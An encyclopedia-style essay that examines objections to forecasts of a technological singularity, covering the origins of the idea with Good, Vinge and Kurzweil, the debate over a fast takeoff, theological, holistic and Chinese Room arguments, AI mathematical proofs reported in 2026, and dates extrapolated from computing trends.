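# Objections to forecasts of a technological singularity, and the case for and against a fast takeoff

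## What a singularity forecast claims

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence rises so fast that nobody can predict what follows. In the usual version of the forecast, people build an artificial intelligence (AI) that is as good at AI research as they are, the machine helps to design a better one, and the process repeats until machines far exceed human ability. Critics have doubted nearly every step of this process, and forecasters who expect it disagree about when it will begin and whether it would take months or decades.

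### Origins of the idea

The word "singularity" comes from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam's one-sentence account does not mention intelligent machines.

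Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and a 1959 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good then developed the idea in two essays. In the first, published in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that engineers who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

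Later writers mostly quote Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

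Good also answered an economic objection. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody had reason to build a machine as intelligent as a person, because people can already produce human brains more easily in the usual way. Good granted that a machine of ordinary attainments would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. That guess is reasonable if human ability is one point on a long scale, which a designer who reaches it will soon pass, but Bowden's objection has merit if each step beyond human ability costs far more than the last. Good gave his guess some support in his notes to the 1962 essay, where he wrote that the human head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy, a limit that does not apply to a machine. Even so, his argument does not establish how fast machines would improve,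 since a machine that can design a better one might need a week or thirty years to do it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that progress would be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drove it, and that this progress would include creating still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines would run such simulations faster still. He saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised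 if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition, a "future period" of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil based his forecast of 2045 on long-run trends in computing.

### Three meanings of the word

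These writers did not all mean the same thing by "singularity". *Models of Singularity* (2011), a survey of the term's uses, finds several meanings in Vinge's essay alone and mentions critics who would drop the word altogether. Three of the meanings matter for judging a forecast.

One claim is that prediction fails beyond the singularity. Vinge calls it "a point where our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the reasoning with the chess computer Deep Blue: a person would have to play at its level to predict its moves, so nobody can foresee what a mind cleverer than any human would do. The example proves less than it seems to, since a spectator who cannot predict the next move can still predict who will win. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, makes a weaker claim. He compares the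 singularity to the event horizon of a black hole and thinks that seeing past it is difficult, but that people can still reason about what lies beyond.

Another meaning is the intelligence explosion, an acceleration driven by AI that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) takes Good's mechanism as the "core sense" of the word, which doesn't require that machines also think ever faster or that anything goes to infinity. Disputes about a fast takeoff are mostly about the singularity in this sense.

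"Singularity" also has a mathematical meaning, in which a quantity reaches infinity in finite time. Something that doubles every year is still finite at every date. But if the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the website of the research group Forethought, analyses growth of this kind but expresses doubt that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The equation must stop fitting the world before the date at which it gives infinity. Kurzweil, too, called talk of infinity irrelevant to his case. The objection that nothing physical grows without limit therefore refutes a literal reading of the equation but leaves the forecast largely unaffected.

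Mixing the meanings produces contradictions. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to make predictions about 2099. That person is predicting what minds beyond the horizon will do, while assuming that those minds will not speed up progress. The term was still ambiguous in July 2026, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" but also described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. He was describing something close to Kurzweil's smooth growth, not claiming that Good's explosion had taken place.

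### When takeoff starts and how long it lasts

Takeoff is the transition from AI that can do AI research at a human level to AI far beyond humans. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less, and a slow one lasts several years or decades. Some writers call these hard and soft takeoff, though the LessWrong entry *Intelligence explosion* distinguishes the two only by how fast machines reach the physical limits. A timeline, by contrast, is the set of dates that a forecaster gives for the start of takeoff or for a given level of ability.

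When AI will match human researchers and how fast it will improve afterwards are separate questions, though people often assume that anyone who expects AI soon also expects it to improve quickly. Two invented forecasts show the difference. Forecaster A thinks machines will match human AI researchers in early 2055 and far surpass humans by the end of that year. Forecaster B thinks machines will match them in 2028 but improve gradually, far surpassing humans only in 2055. Both expect superintelligence in the same year, but A expects society to have a few months to get used to machine researchers, while B expects it to have 27 years.

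Different evidence counts against each of them. Proof that today's methods cannot produce a competent machine researcher would undermine B's 2028 date but barely affect A's forecast. Proof that AI research needs long experiments, which no amount of intelligence can speed up, would stretch A's few months into years but hardly affect B's forecast. Chalmers (2012) comes close to defending A's combination. He argues for taking an intelligence explosion seriously but commits himself only to superintelligent systems "within centuries", and only if certain defeating conditions do not hold.

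### Five linked claims

A forecast of a singularity in the near future is a chain of five claims.

1. Machines can be intelligent. They can do the intellectual work that people do, AI research included. Vinge acknowledged the "widely respected arguments" of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle to the contrary, and accepted that if either was right the singularity might never come.

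2. They will be soon. Good and Vinge both reasoned largely from hardware. Good compared the number and speed of electronic components with those of the neurons in the brain, and Vinge relied on the steady improvement of computers over the preceding decades.

3. They will then speed up their own improvement. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build better ones still. The term alone does not imply acceleration: *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it even to cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The most demanding version of the claim is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips.

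4. Money and governments will let this continue. Good reckoned that simulating every neuron of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, and doubted that anyone would put up more than about £100 million before seeing the machine work. On governments, Vinge thought that automation gave such an advantage in trade and war that a country which banned it would merely ensure that someone else got there first.

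5. The world will change quickly as a result. Good's 1962 essay has medicine making "giant strides every month". An editor of the volume added a note of dissent: some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

Each claim depends on the ones before it, so moderate doubts compound. Someone who gave each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all of them together only about 33 per cent. A claim can also be partly true. Machines might double the pace of AI research but speed it up no further, which would matter a great deal to the companies involved but would not be an intelligence explosion.

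### What an objection can do to a timeline

Suppose a forecaster expects takeoff to start in 2030, to last a year, and to end with machines a million times as productive as human researchers. An objection can affect this forecast in four ways.

An objection can rule out a singularity at any date. This would follow if Searle or Penrose is right that machines lack something human minds have, and if AI research requires it.

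An objection can postpone the start of a forecast takeoff without changing its speed, so that a year-long rise begins in 2060 instead of 2030. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines where some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which might make the shortfall a factor of ten billion. The difference is about 23 doublings, or some 46 years if computers double in power every two years. But Vinge concluded that with the larger shortfall the singularity might never happen, because engineers might fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, and computers would then stop improving before they closed the gap.

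Another objection is that the rise would be slower, taking ten or thirty years instead of the forecaster's one. The usual reason is a bottleneck, an input or step that limits overall progress however plentiful everything else becomes. For example, if a clinical trial has to follow patients for two years, a smarter designer cannot get the result sooner.

An objection can also hold that takeoff would start on time and at the expected pace but level off early, at a lower ceiling. In 1962 Good wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would run into organisational problems it couldn't overcome, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large, though he bet against any such ceiling. Vinge distinguished machines that merely think faster than people from machines that think better, and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight. A ceiling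 that allowed only faster thought would rule out much of what he had in mind. Whether a ceiling would prevent a singularity depends on its height. Machines that stopped at twice human ability would not bring one, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that growth can be explosive across many orders of magnitude before it levels off.

### Kurzweil's list of criticisms

Kurzweil's book ended with a long chapter of replies to critics, and many headings in the later debate come from that chapter's list of criticisms. *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, a web page by Alan, reprints much of the chapter in place of any answer of his own to people who doubt AI. The list has thirteen entries, not counting plain incredulity, which Kurzweil treated separately.

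| Criticism from | Objection | Kurzweil's reply in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Malthus (limits to growth) | Exponential growth runs out of resources | Limits exist, but computing needs so little matter and energy that they are very far off |
| Software | Hardware races ahead while software is stuck | Software improves too, more slowly, and brain research will supply methods |
| Analog processing | Digital bits are too rigid to match a brain | Digital machines can simulate analog processes as finely as necessary |
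| Complexity of neural processing | Real neurons are far more complex than the models | Realistic models exist, and the genome holds a manageable amount of design information |
| Microtubules and quantum computing | Consciousness depends on quantum computing inside neurons | No evidence supports this, and machines could use quantum effects as well |
| Church–Turing thesis | Humans solve problems that no computer can | Humans cannot solve those problems in general either |
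| Failure rates | Complex computer systems fail too often | Failure rates in critical systems are very low |
| Lock-in | Investment in existing infrastructure blocks change | Information technology has changed rapidly in spite of it |
| Ontology | A computer follows rules and understands nothing | Understanding belongs to the whole system, as it does in a brain |
| Rich–poor divide | The rich will get opportunities that others lack | Prices fall until the technology is almost free |
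| Government regulation | Regulation will slow or stop progress | It has had little measurable effect so far |
| Theism | Matter alone cannot account for the human mind | Machines as complex as brains will be no more "hollow" than people |
| Holism | Only biological processes can create organic wholes | Machines can use the same principles |

The list's emphasis reflects when it was written. Seven of the thirteen objections, including theism and holism, concern whether a machine could match a human mind at all. None directly concerns whether machines that do AI research would keep accelerating it, which is the step a fast takeoff most depends on.

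## Theological and holistic objections: can a machine be intelligent at all?

The oldest objections to forecasts of a singularity deny their first premise, that a machine can do the intellectual work people do. Religious critics hold that only a soul, or a person made by God, can think. Holists hold that intelligence belongs to a living body or a member of a culture, and that engineers cannot assemble it from parts.

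Critics who deny that a machine could be intelligent may mean that it could not be conscious, have a soul, have moral standing, or perform the tasks an intelligent person performs. A singularity forecast requires only that machines can perform those tasks, because a machine that designs better AI systems will speed up AI research whether or not it feels anything.

### Thinking and the soul

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing then answered the objections he expected, starting with the theological one. According to this objection, no animal or machine can think, because thinking is a function of the immortal soul, and God has given a soul to every man and woman but to no animal or machine.

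Turing rejected the theological objection entirely, but he tried to answer it in theological terms. He would have found it more convincing if it had grouped animals with people, because the gap between living and lifeless things seemed to him greater than the gap between people and other animals. He also thought that the line one religion draws between beings with and without souls must look arbitrary to members of another, although his example, a supposed Muslim belief that women have no souls, was false. His main reply was that an omnipotent God can give a soul to an elephant, perhaps along with a mutation that gives it a suitable brain, and can do the same for a machine. Its engineers would not be usurping God's power to create souls, any more than parents do when they have a child.

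This argument answers the claim that God could not give a machine a soul, but not the claim that he has not done so and will not. Turing himself called it "mere speculation". He relied as much on theology's poor record in such matters, noting that people in Galileo's time had quoted Joshua and the Psalms against the Copernican theory. The objection still has a defender in the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord, whose *God, souls, and Turing* (2010) disputes what he called Turing's "purported" refutation.

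In its simplest form, the theological objection implies nothing about how well a machine can perform. Even if only a soul can think, a machine could write flawless proofs without thinking. Turing suspected that people who held the objection "would probably not be interested in any criteria". The objection bears on forecasts only with the added premise that some particular work requires a soul, which people could test by giving that work to a machine.

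### Performing tasks and being a person

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), issued by two Vatican departments, sets out the Catholic Church's view of how human and machine intelligence differ. It objects to judging intelligence purely by function, as Turing's game does, so that a system counts as intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it arrives at them. Following Thomas Aquinas, it describes human intelligence as two activities of one faculty: *ratio*, reasoning from step to step, and *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, which reasoning needs as a starting point. On this view, the faculty belongs to the whole person, body and soul, and develops through sensation, emotion and dealings with others. People can learn from an illness or a sunset in a way that no device working only with data can match, and AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

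The Vatican also holds that only human beings are moral agents, who act freely and answer for the consequences. It considers AI a tool, not a person, and says AI can imitate empathetic replies but cannot feel empathy. In its view, a person's worth comes from being made in the image of God and does not depend on skills or achievements, so machines could surpass people at every task without gaining that worth or diminishing it.

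These objections are compatible with machines performing well. The Vatican grants that AI can produce text and images with a speed and skill that often rival or surpass people's, replace people in many specialized fields, and suggest solutions its programmers did not foresee. It mentions the prediction that AI will reach superintelligence and treats it as hypothetical, but does not argue that it is impossible. It also warns that AI may become harder to control as systems learn more independently.

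Two passages come closer to setting a limit on what AI can do. In one, the Vatican writes that AI remains "fundamentally confined to a logical-mathematical framework" and that this imposes inherent limitations. In the other, it writes that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" or form authentic relationships. Because of the word "currently", the second passage describes the AI of 2025. The first would matter to a forecast only if AI research required something outside that framework, and most of AI research consists of mathematics, programming and the analysis of experiments. A defender of the Vatican's view could reply that choosing which problem is worth working on takes *intellectus*. That may be so, but it implies that machines will choose badly, which researchers can test.

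The pope has since addressed AI himself in *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, which is a letter that carries more authority than a note from Vatican departments. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on capital and labour (Holy See Press Office, 2026). Leo XIV calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance" and devotes a section to responsibility, transparency and governance. He treats transhumanism and posthumanism, movements that hope to enhance human beings or move beyond them, as narratives underlying the technology, and contrasts them with an "authentic" way of becoming more than human, through grace. He objects here to what some people hope to get from AI, which is a separate matter from how capable it will become.

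A quarter of a century earlier, William Dembski had raised a different religious objection in response to Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Dembski is a mathematician and philosopher best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that living things show evidence of a designer. He made his case in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (1999), an essay in First Things, a magazine of religion and public life. A shortened version became a chapter of a 2002 book of the same name, in which Kurzweil answered his critics.

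Dembski defines a machine as a system of physical parts whose motions and changes describe it completely. He infers a "replacement principle", which says that swapping a part for a physically identical one does not alter the machine. A perfect replica is then as good as the original, and a machine's past matters only through its present state. Dembski thinks this makes the idea of a machine with a spiritual life nonsensical. Suppose that just before death, an accident gives an axe murderer the brain state of Mother Teresa. If he is a machine, the accident has made him a saint, whereas in the Christian tradition people become saints through long perseverance and divine grace. Dembski also argues that a machine could not commune with God. If God acted on it to make his presence known, something other than its physical parts would be affecting its state, so it would no longer fit Dembski's definition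 of a machine.

The argument about communion depends heavily on that definition, and the one about history won't persuade readers who think that people are physical systems too. Even if Dembski is right on both points, he has shown only that a machine's spirituality would be impoverished, which is all he set out to show in that part of the essay. A forecaster can accept that conclusion without changing the forecast. Dembski also counts it against machines that an exact copy is as good as the original, but that property is a reason to expect fast progress, because a company that trains one competent machine researcher can run thousands of copies.

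### Behaviour without understanding

The best-known secular argument that computers lack something minds have is the Chinese Room. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions. He matches the characters to the rules by shape and passes back answers that read like a native speaker's, but he understands none of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

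Kurzweil credited the understanding to the whole system, here the man and the rulebook together. Searle had already answered a version of this argument by saying that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. Kurzweil also accused Searle of assuming what he was trying to prove, in *One Half an Argument*, an essay on the website Edge aimed mainly at the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He wrote that people could already emulate a neuron in detail, or even a large cluster of neurons, so a critic had to explain at what point between a cluster and a whole brain the emulation would stop working. Searle's general answer to arguments from simulation was that simulating a thing does not reproduce it, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet.

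Philosophers still disagree about Searle's Chinese room argument, but a forecast does not depend on who is right, because the argument assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Although a simulated storm gets nothing wet, a proof can be valid even if the system that produced it understood nothing. Likewise, if the room were asked how to train a neural network, its answers would be just as useful, and the people outside could build the network.

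Chalmers argues in his 2010 paper that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on what systems can do, including how well they can design other systems. A reader who thinks that only conscious beings are truly intelligent can replace "intelligent" with "behaves as if intelligent", and the argument still works. Arguments like Searle's bear on other matters, such as whether a person who copied her mind into a computer would survive. Kurzweil and the Yale computer scientist David Gelernter started from the same distinction between intelligent behavior and consciousness in a debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 2006. They discussed whether people could build conscious machines or were "limited to building super-intelligent robotic 'zombies'", according to KurzweilAI's *Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness* (2006). Super-intelligent machines without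 consciousness would be enough for the intelligence explosion Good described.

One version of the argument from consciousness would threaten the forecast. It holds that people can do certain things only because they are conscious, so an unconscious machine will fail to do them. Turing quotes the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that the only way to be sure of anyone's feelings is to be that person, yet people politely assume that everyone thinks. He imagined questioning a machine about its sonnet, and doubted that Jefferson would call it "an easy contrivance" if it could defend its choice of words. Jefferson could still have refused to accept the machine as equal to a brain, because he required that felt emotion cause the sonnet, however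 good it was. Evidence can count against a critic who instead predicts that the sonnet will be bad.

### Predictions about what machines cannot do

Dembski made some predictions of this kind. In the First Things essay he wrote that computers cannot cope when a decision calls for common sense and the information is incomplete. He called this the frame problem, a term that originally meant only the difficulty of specifying for a logic program which facts stay the same after an action. As a test, he gave a story in which a man walks into a bar and asks for a glass of water, the bartender pulls a gun and shouts at him to get out, and the man says thank you and leaves. People can work out that the man had hiccups and that the fright cured them. Dembski wrote that computers "haven't a clue", and that nobody had reason to accept researchers' promises to solve the problem with more time and money.

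Dembski went further in *The Primacy of the First Person*, a July 2002 reply to Kurzweil, where he argued that patterns do not interpret themselves. A book informs only when somebody reads it, and he thought a brain was a kind of text that an irreducible "I" reads. Kurzweil had joked that if this "extra-material stuff" existed, he would like to know where to get some, and Dembski answered that the "I" making the request was the stuff in question. Dembski also questioned whether a machine that matched the brain state for state would match its abilities. He pointed out that Mozart and his contemporary Muzio Clementi could each in principle have written down any piece the other did, but Mozart was much the better composer.

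The Mozart comparison weakens Dembski's argument. A program that reproduced every note Mozart would have written, in response to everything he heard, would match Mozart's ability to compose by any test listeners could apply, and Clementi did not do this. Dembski was more persuasive when he listed what he had not seen computers do: solve the frame problem, understand language better than a three-year-old, compose a Chopin prelude from scratch, or invent complex devices that stop working if any part is missing. In 2003 he told Evangelicals Now, in *Creation questions*, that Kurzweil's forecast was "a pipe dream" and that there was no evidence that either intelligence or consciousness had anything to do with computation.

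He described the computers of 2002 accurately enough, but his claim about language has since failed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a character, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. That is far beyond a three-year-old, although five minutes of small talk is not a severe test of understanding. The hiccups story is not a severe test either, because it has circulated so widely as a riddle that a language model might repeat an explanation from its training data.

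Unsolved problems make a better test, because no one could have written down the answers for the machine to learn. In 2026, machines solved several famous open problems in mathematics.

- **Navier–Stokes.** In September OpenAI published a solution to a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science (September 2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. It shows that a fluid obeying the equations can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

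- **Aaronson–Ambainis.** In November an AI system run by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of its run, according to The Quantum Insider (November 2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who had posed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had worked through the proof and understood it.

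- **Matrix multiplication.** Mathematicians had spent decades reducing the number of steps needed to multiply two large grids of numbers. For grids with n rows and columns they had reached about n to the power 2.37, and many expected the true exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier (November 2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the AI-generated proof that it is exactly 2.25.

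These results refute the claim that intelligence, in the sense of ability, has nothing to do with computation. They also bear on Dembski's point about devices, because a long proof, like a device, fails if one necessary step is missing, and a checking program finds the gap. The matrix result is hard to explain as repetition of what people already believed, since many believed otherwise.

The results are weaker evidence against a subtler argument that Dembski borrowed from the psychologist Geoffrey Miller. According to this argument, programs that search for solutions by imitating evolution succeed only because engineers build their own knowledge and common sense into the measure of success. Today's models similarly learn from human writing and are trained toward goals that people have chosen. If all of a machine's abilities came from people in this way, they might level off near those of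 the people it learned from. The proofs count against a strict version of the idea, since no human already had those proofs. But a computer can check an answer in mathematics without anyone's common sense, so success there does not guarantee success where nobody can write down what a good answer looks like.

The same caution applies to *Antiqua et Nova*. If AI's limits lie outside a "logical-mathematical framework", mathematics is where AI is least likely to fail, so the proofs neither support nor weaken the Vatican's statements about conscience, empathy and personhood.

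### Organisms as wholes

The biochemist Michael Denton based his objection on biology. In *Organism and Machine*, his chapter of the 2002 book, he argued that the parts of a machine come before the whole, while the parts of an organism depend on the whole for their existence. A factory can make a gear or a transistor separately, and the part has the same properties on the workbench as in the finished machine. A liver grows inside a body that it helps to keep alive, and it dies if a surgeon removes it and leaves it on a table. Immanuel Kant had described living things similarly in 1790, as wholes in which each part produces the others.

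Denton's main example was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a definite shape, and the position of each amino acid depends on forces from many others, some far along the chain. Nobody can work out the shape by folding one section at a time and joining the results. If living things have this kind of unity down to their molecules and machines do not, intelligence may be one of the properties that only living things can have.

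Kurzweil accepted much of the description but thought engineers could use the same principles, through self-organizing methods such as neural networks. Neural networks were then modest programs for recognizing patterns. His reply is much stronger now that the leading AI systems are neural networks, because nobody assembles a trained network from separately designed parts.

A large network contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. A training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, given the present values of all the others. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats the process a huge number of times. No engineer designs an individual weight or tests it separately. In Denton's terms, the weights exist through the whole, because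 each has a function only in relation to the rest. A weight copied into a different network would do nothing useful there.

Denton could answer that people still design the overall layout of the network, and that it runs on chips made of independent parts. Both points are true, but if the difference between organisms and machines lies only in the chips, he would need a reason to think that independent parts in the chips restrict what the network running on them can do. His own example of proteins makes that harder to argue. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), by John Jumper and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a neural network that predicts the folded shape of most proteins from their amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as a laboratory measurement. This shows that a machine can deal with a whole whose parts depend on one another, provided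 that it does not have to work on them one at a time, although proteins are still holistic and predicting a fold is not the same as folding.

Part of the objection is sound. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, argues on secular grounds that biologists are wrong to treat the machine as a theory of what an organism is. An organism's activities serve to keep it going, whereas a machine serves the purposes of whoever made or uses it. No trained network grows its own hardware or repairs itself when a chip fails, and answering a question does not help to keep it in existence. This difference may matter to whether machines can have interests of their own, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to be bad at designing AI systems.

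### Intelligence in a body and a culture

Other critics accept that machines can be intelligent but think that forecasters misunderstand intelligence. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, answered Good's argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). Good had treated intelligence as a property of a single machine, but Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and other people, and that no part can improve far beyond the rest. He asked whether a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus would learn to control eight limbs, or even survive for more than a few days. He also noted that children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. And if the brain were the main limit on achievement, he argued, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems far beyond everyone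 else's reach, but most of them lead fairly ordinary lives.

Chollet argues that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions built up over thousands of years. People today can do far more than people 10,000 years ago, though their brains are much the same. In his view, designing better AI takes a whole civilization, and a single machine could no more do it alone than a single person could.

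Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a related argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that minds combine many abilities in different proportions, so intelligence is not a single quantity that an engineer can turn up. A squirrel can remember where it has buried thousands of nuts, which no person can do, but people don't consider squirrels more intelligent than humans. New machines would likewise be better than humans at some things and worse at others, so "smarter than humans" would have no clear meaning. Kelly expected many new kinds of thinking, which could not be ranked on a single scale with superintelligence at the top.

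Both are right that surroundings matter, which Good passed over, but a better brain can make a great difference even in the same surroundings. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned to respond to many spoken requests but never to speak, so a human upbringing was not enough without a human brain. Chollet's comparison between people with high and ordinary IQs covers only the narrow range of human brains, so it is little guide to brains well outside that range.

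Chalmers had offered an answer to Kelly's point in 2010. His argument requires, first, some ability that lets a system create others with more of that ability, which could be as narrow as designing AI systems. Second, other important abilities must rise along with it. Neither requirement assumes that intelligence is a single quantity. Kelly's squirrel is not a counterexample, because remembering where nuts are does not help squirrels produce offspring with better memories. The second requirement is less certain to be met. Machines might become superb at AI research but remain mediocre at running a hospital, in which case the intelligence explosion would happen but would change less than people expect.

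AI developers have in effect supplied their models with culture. They train them on a large part of what people have written, which is how a system without a childhood learns mathematics, and give them computers to use and other models to work with. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem resemble Chollet's picture of intelligence as a collective activity more closely than Good's lone machine. A forecast of self-improvement can also involve many systems working inside companies full of people and computers. Chollet's remaining objection is about pace. If progress depends on the whole system, cleverer machines will have to wait for other parts of it, such as new data, experiments and chips, and improvement could be much slower than the machines' abilities alone would suggest.

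### The charge that the singularity is a religion

Some critics object to belief in the singularity itself, which they call a religion or a replacement for one. Like religious prophecies, the forecasts of Kurzweil and others describe a coming event that will transform the world and end death for those who join in. Dembski, himself a Christian, complained in *First Things* that people like Kurzweil were offering the benefits of religion "without its ontological burdens", and pointed to several scientists who had looked to computers for immortality. Lanier wrote in *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000) that some of his colleagues had adopted a kind of eschatology, a doctrine of the last days, centred on computers. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci traced the parallels in detail in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), from dissatisfaction with bodily life to the promise of a new and purified one.

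Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* that the similarity to religion was understandable, but he had not been looking for a substitute faith. He said he began studying technology trends to time the release of his own inventions. His account is plausible, but it can't settle much, because people are poor judges of their own motives.

In any case, his motives don't decide the matter. If astronomers calculated that a large asteroid would hit the Earth in 2060, their announcement would also resemble a prophecy of the end of the world, and some people would respond with religious fervour, but we would test the claim by checking the orbit. The objectors' motives can be questioned too. Turing thought the theological objection was popular because people wish to believe they are superior to the rest of creation, and that this wish was likely to be strong in intellectuals because they value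 thinking so highly. Even if he was right, thinking could still be a function of the soul.

A belief's resemblance to religion does affect how far to trust the believer. Someone who longs for the singularity, or dreads it, may accept weak arguments and overlook difficulties, so their confidence is poor evidence. That is a good reason to ask for their data and reasoning. Once a forecaster has supplied these, a critic has to find a mistake in them to rebut the forecast.

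### Effect on the timeline

If a machine could never do the work of an AI researcher because it lacks a soul, a living body or an "I" to interpret its patterns, there would never be a takeoff. The results of 2026 make this hard to maintain. Machines still do parts of AI research worse than people, but anyone who holds that they always will has to explain why that work requires a soul or a body when proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades did not. To the extent that Chollet and Kelly are right that intelligence is situated, machine intelligence would improve more slowly or reach a lower limit.

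Even if machines lack consciousness, a soul or the worth of a person, that is no reason to change the dates in a forecast. A forecaster who expects takeoff to begin in 2030 and last a year can agree with Searle about understanding and with the Vatican about human dignity without changing either estimate.

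## Dates drawn from trends, and how past forecasts have fared

Most forecasts of when machines will do AI research extend a trend. The forecaster picks a quantity that has grown steadily, decides what level of it the predicted event requires, and works out when the trend will reach that level. If the quantity doubles at regular intervals, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed.

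A forecaster can badly misjudge the level a quantity must reach before an event happens and still get a useful date. If the quantity doubles every year and the forecaster sets the level a thousand times too low, the event comes only ten years later than predicted, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand. An error in the doubling time matters more, since doubling every two years instead of every year makes the whole wait twice as long. The worst mistake is to follow a quantity that has little to do with the event, and the forecaster can't detect this from the arithmetic.

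### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil held that information technologies improve exponentially because people use each generation of tools to build the next, a pattern he called the law of accelerating returns. Moore's law is the best-known case, but Kurzweil's own curve shows how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money buys, starting with the mechanical calculators of about 1900.

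To turn the curve into a date, Kurzweil needed to know how much calculation a brain does. In his 2006 reply to Kevin Kelly, he says he estimated this in four ways, starting from working models of particular brain regions. The estimates ranged from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and he used the highest as a precaution. He thought a thousand dollars would buy that much computing in the early 2020s. He expected the software to take longer, because researchers would need about twenty years to work out how several hundred regions of the brain process information. He therefore predicted human-level AI in 2029.

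Kurzweil's date of 2045 comes from another calculation, in *The Singularity Is Near*. He reckoned that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A world spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would then add 10³⁵ calculations per second annually. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each come to 10²⁶, so one year's new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all the people alive. He considered that change large enough to call the singularity.

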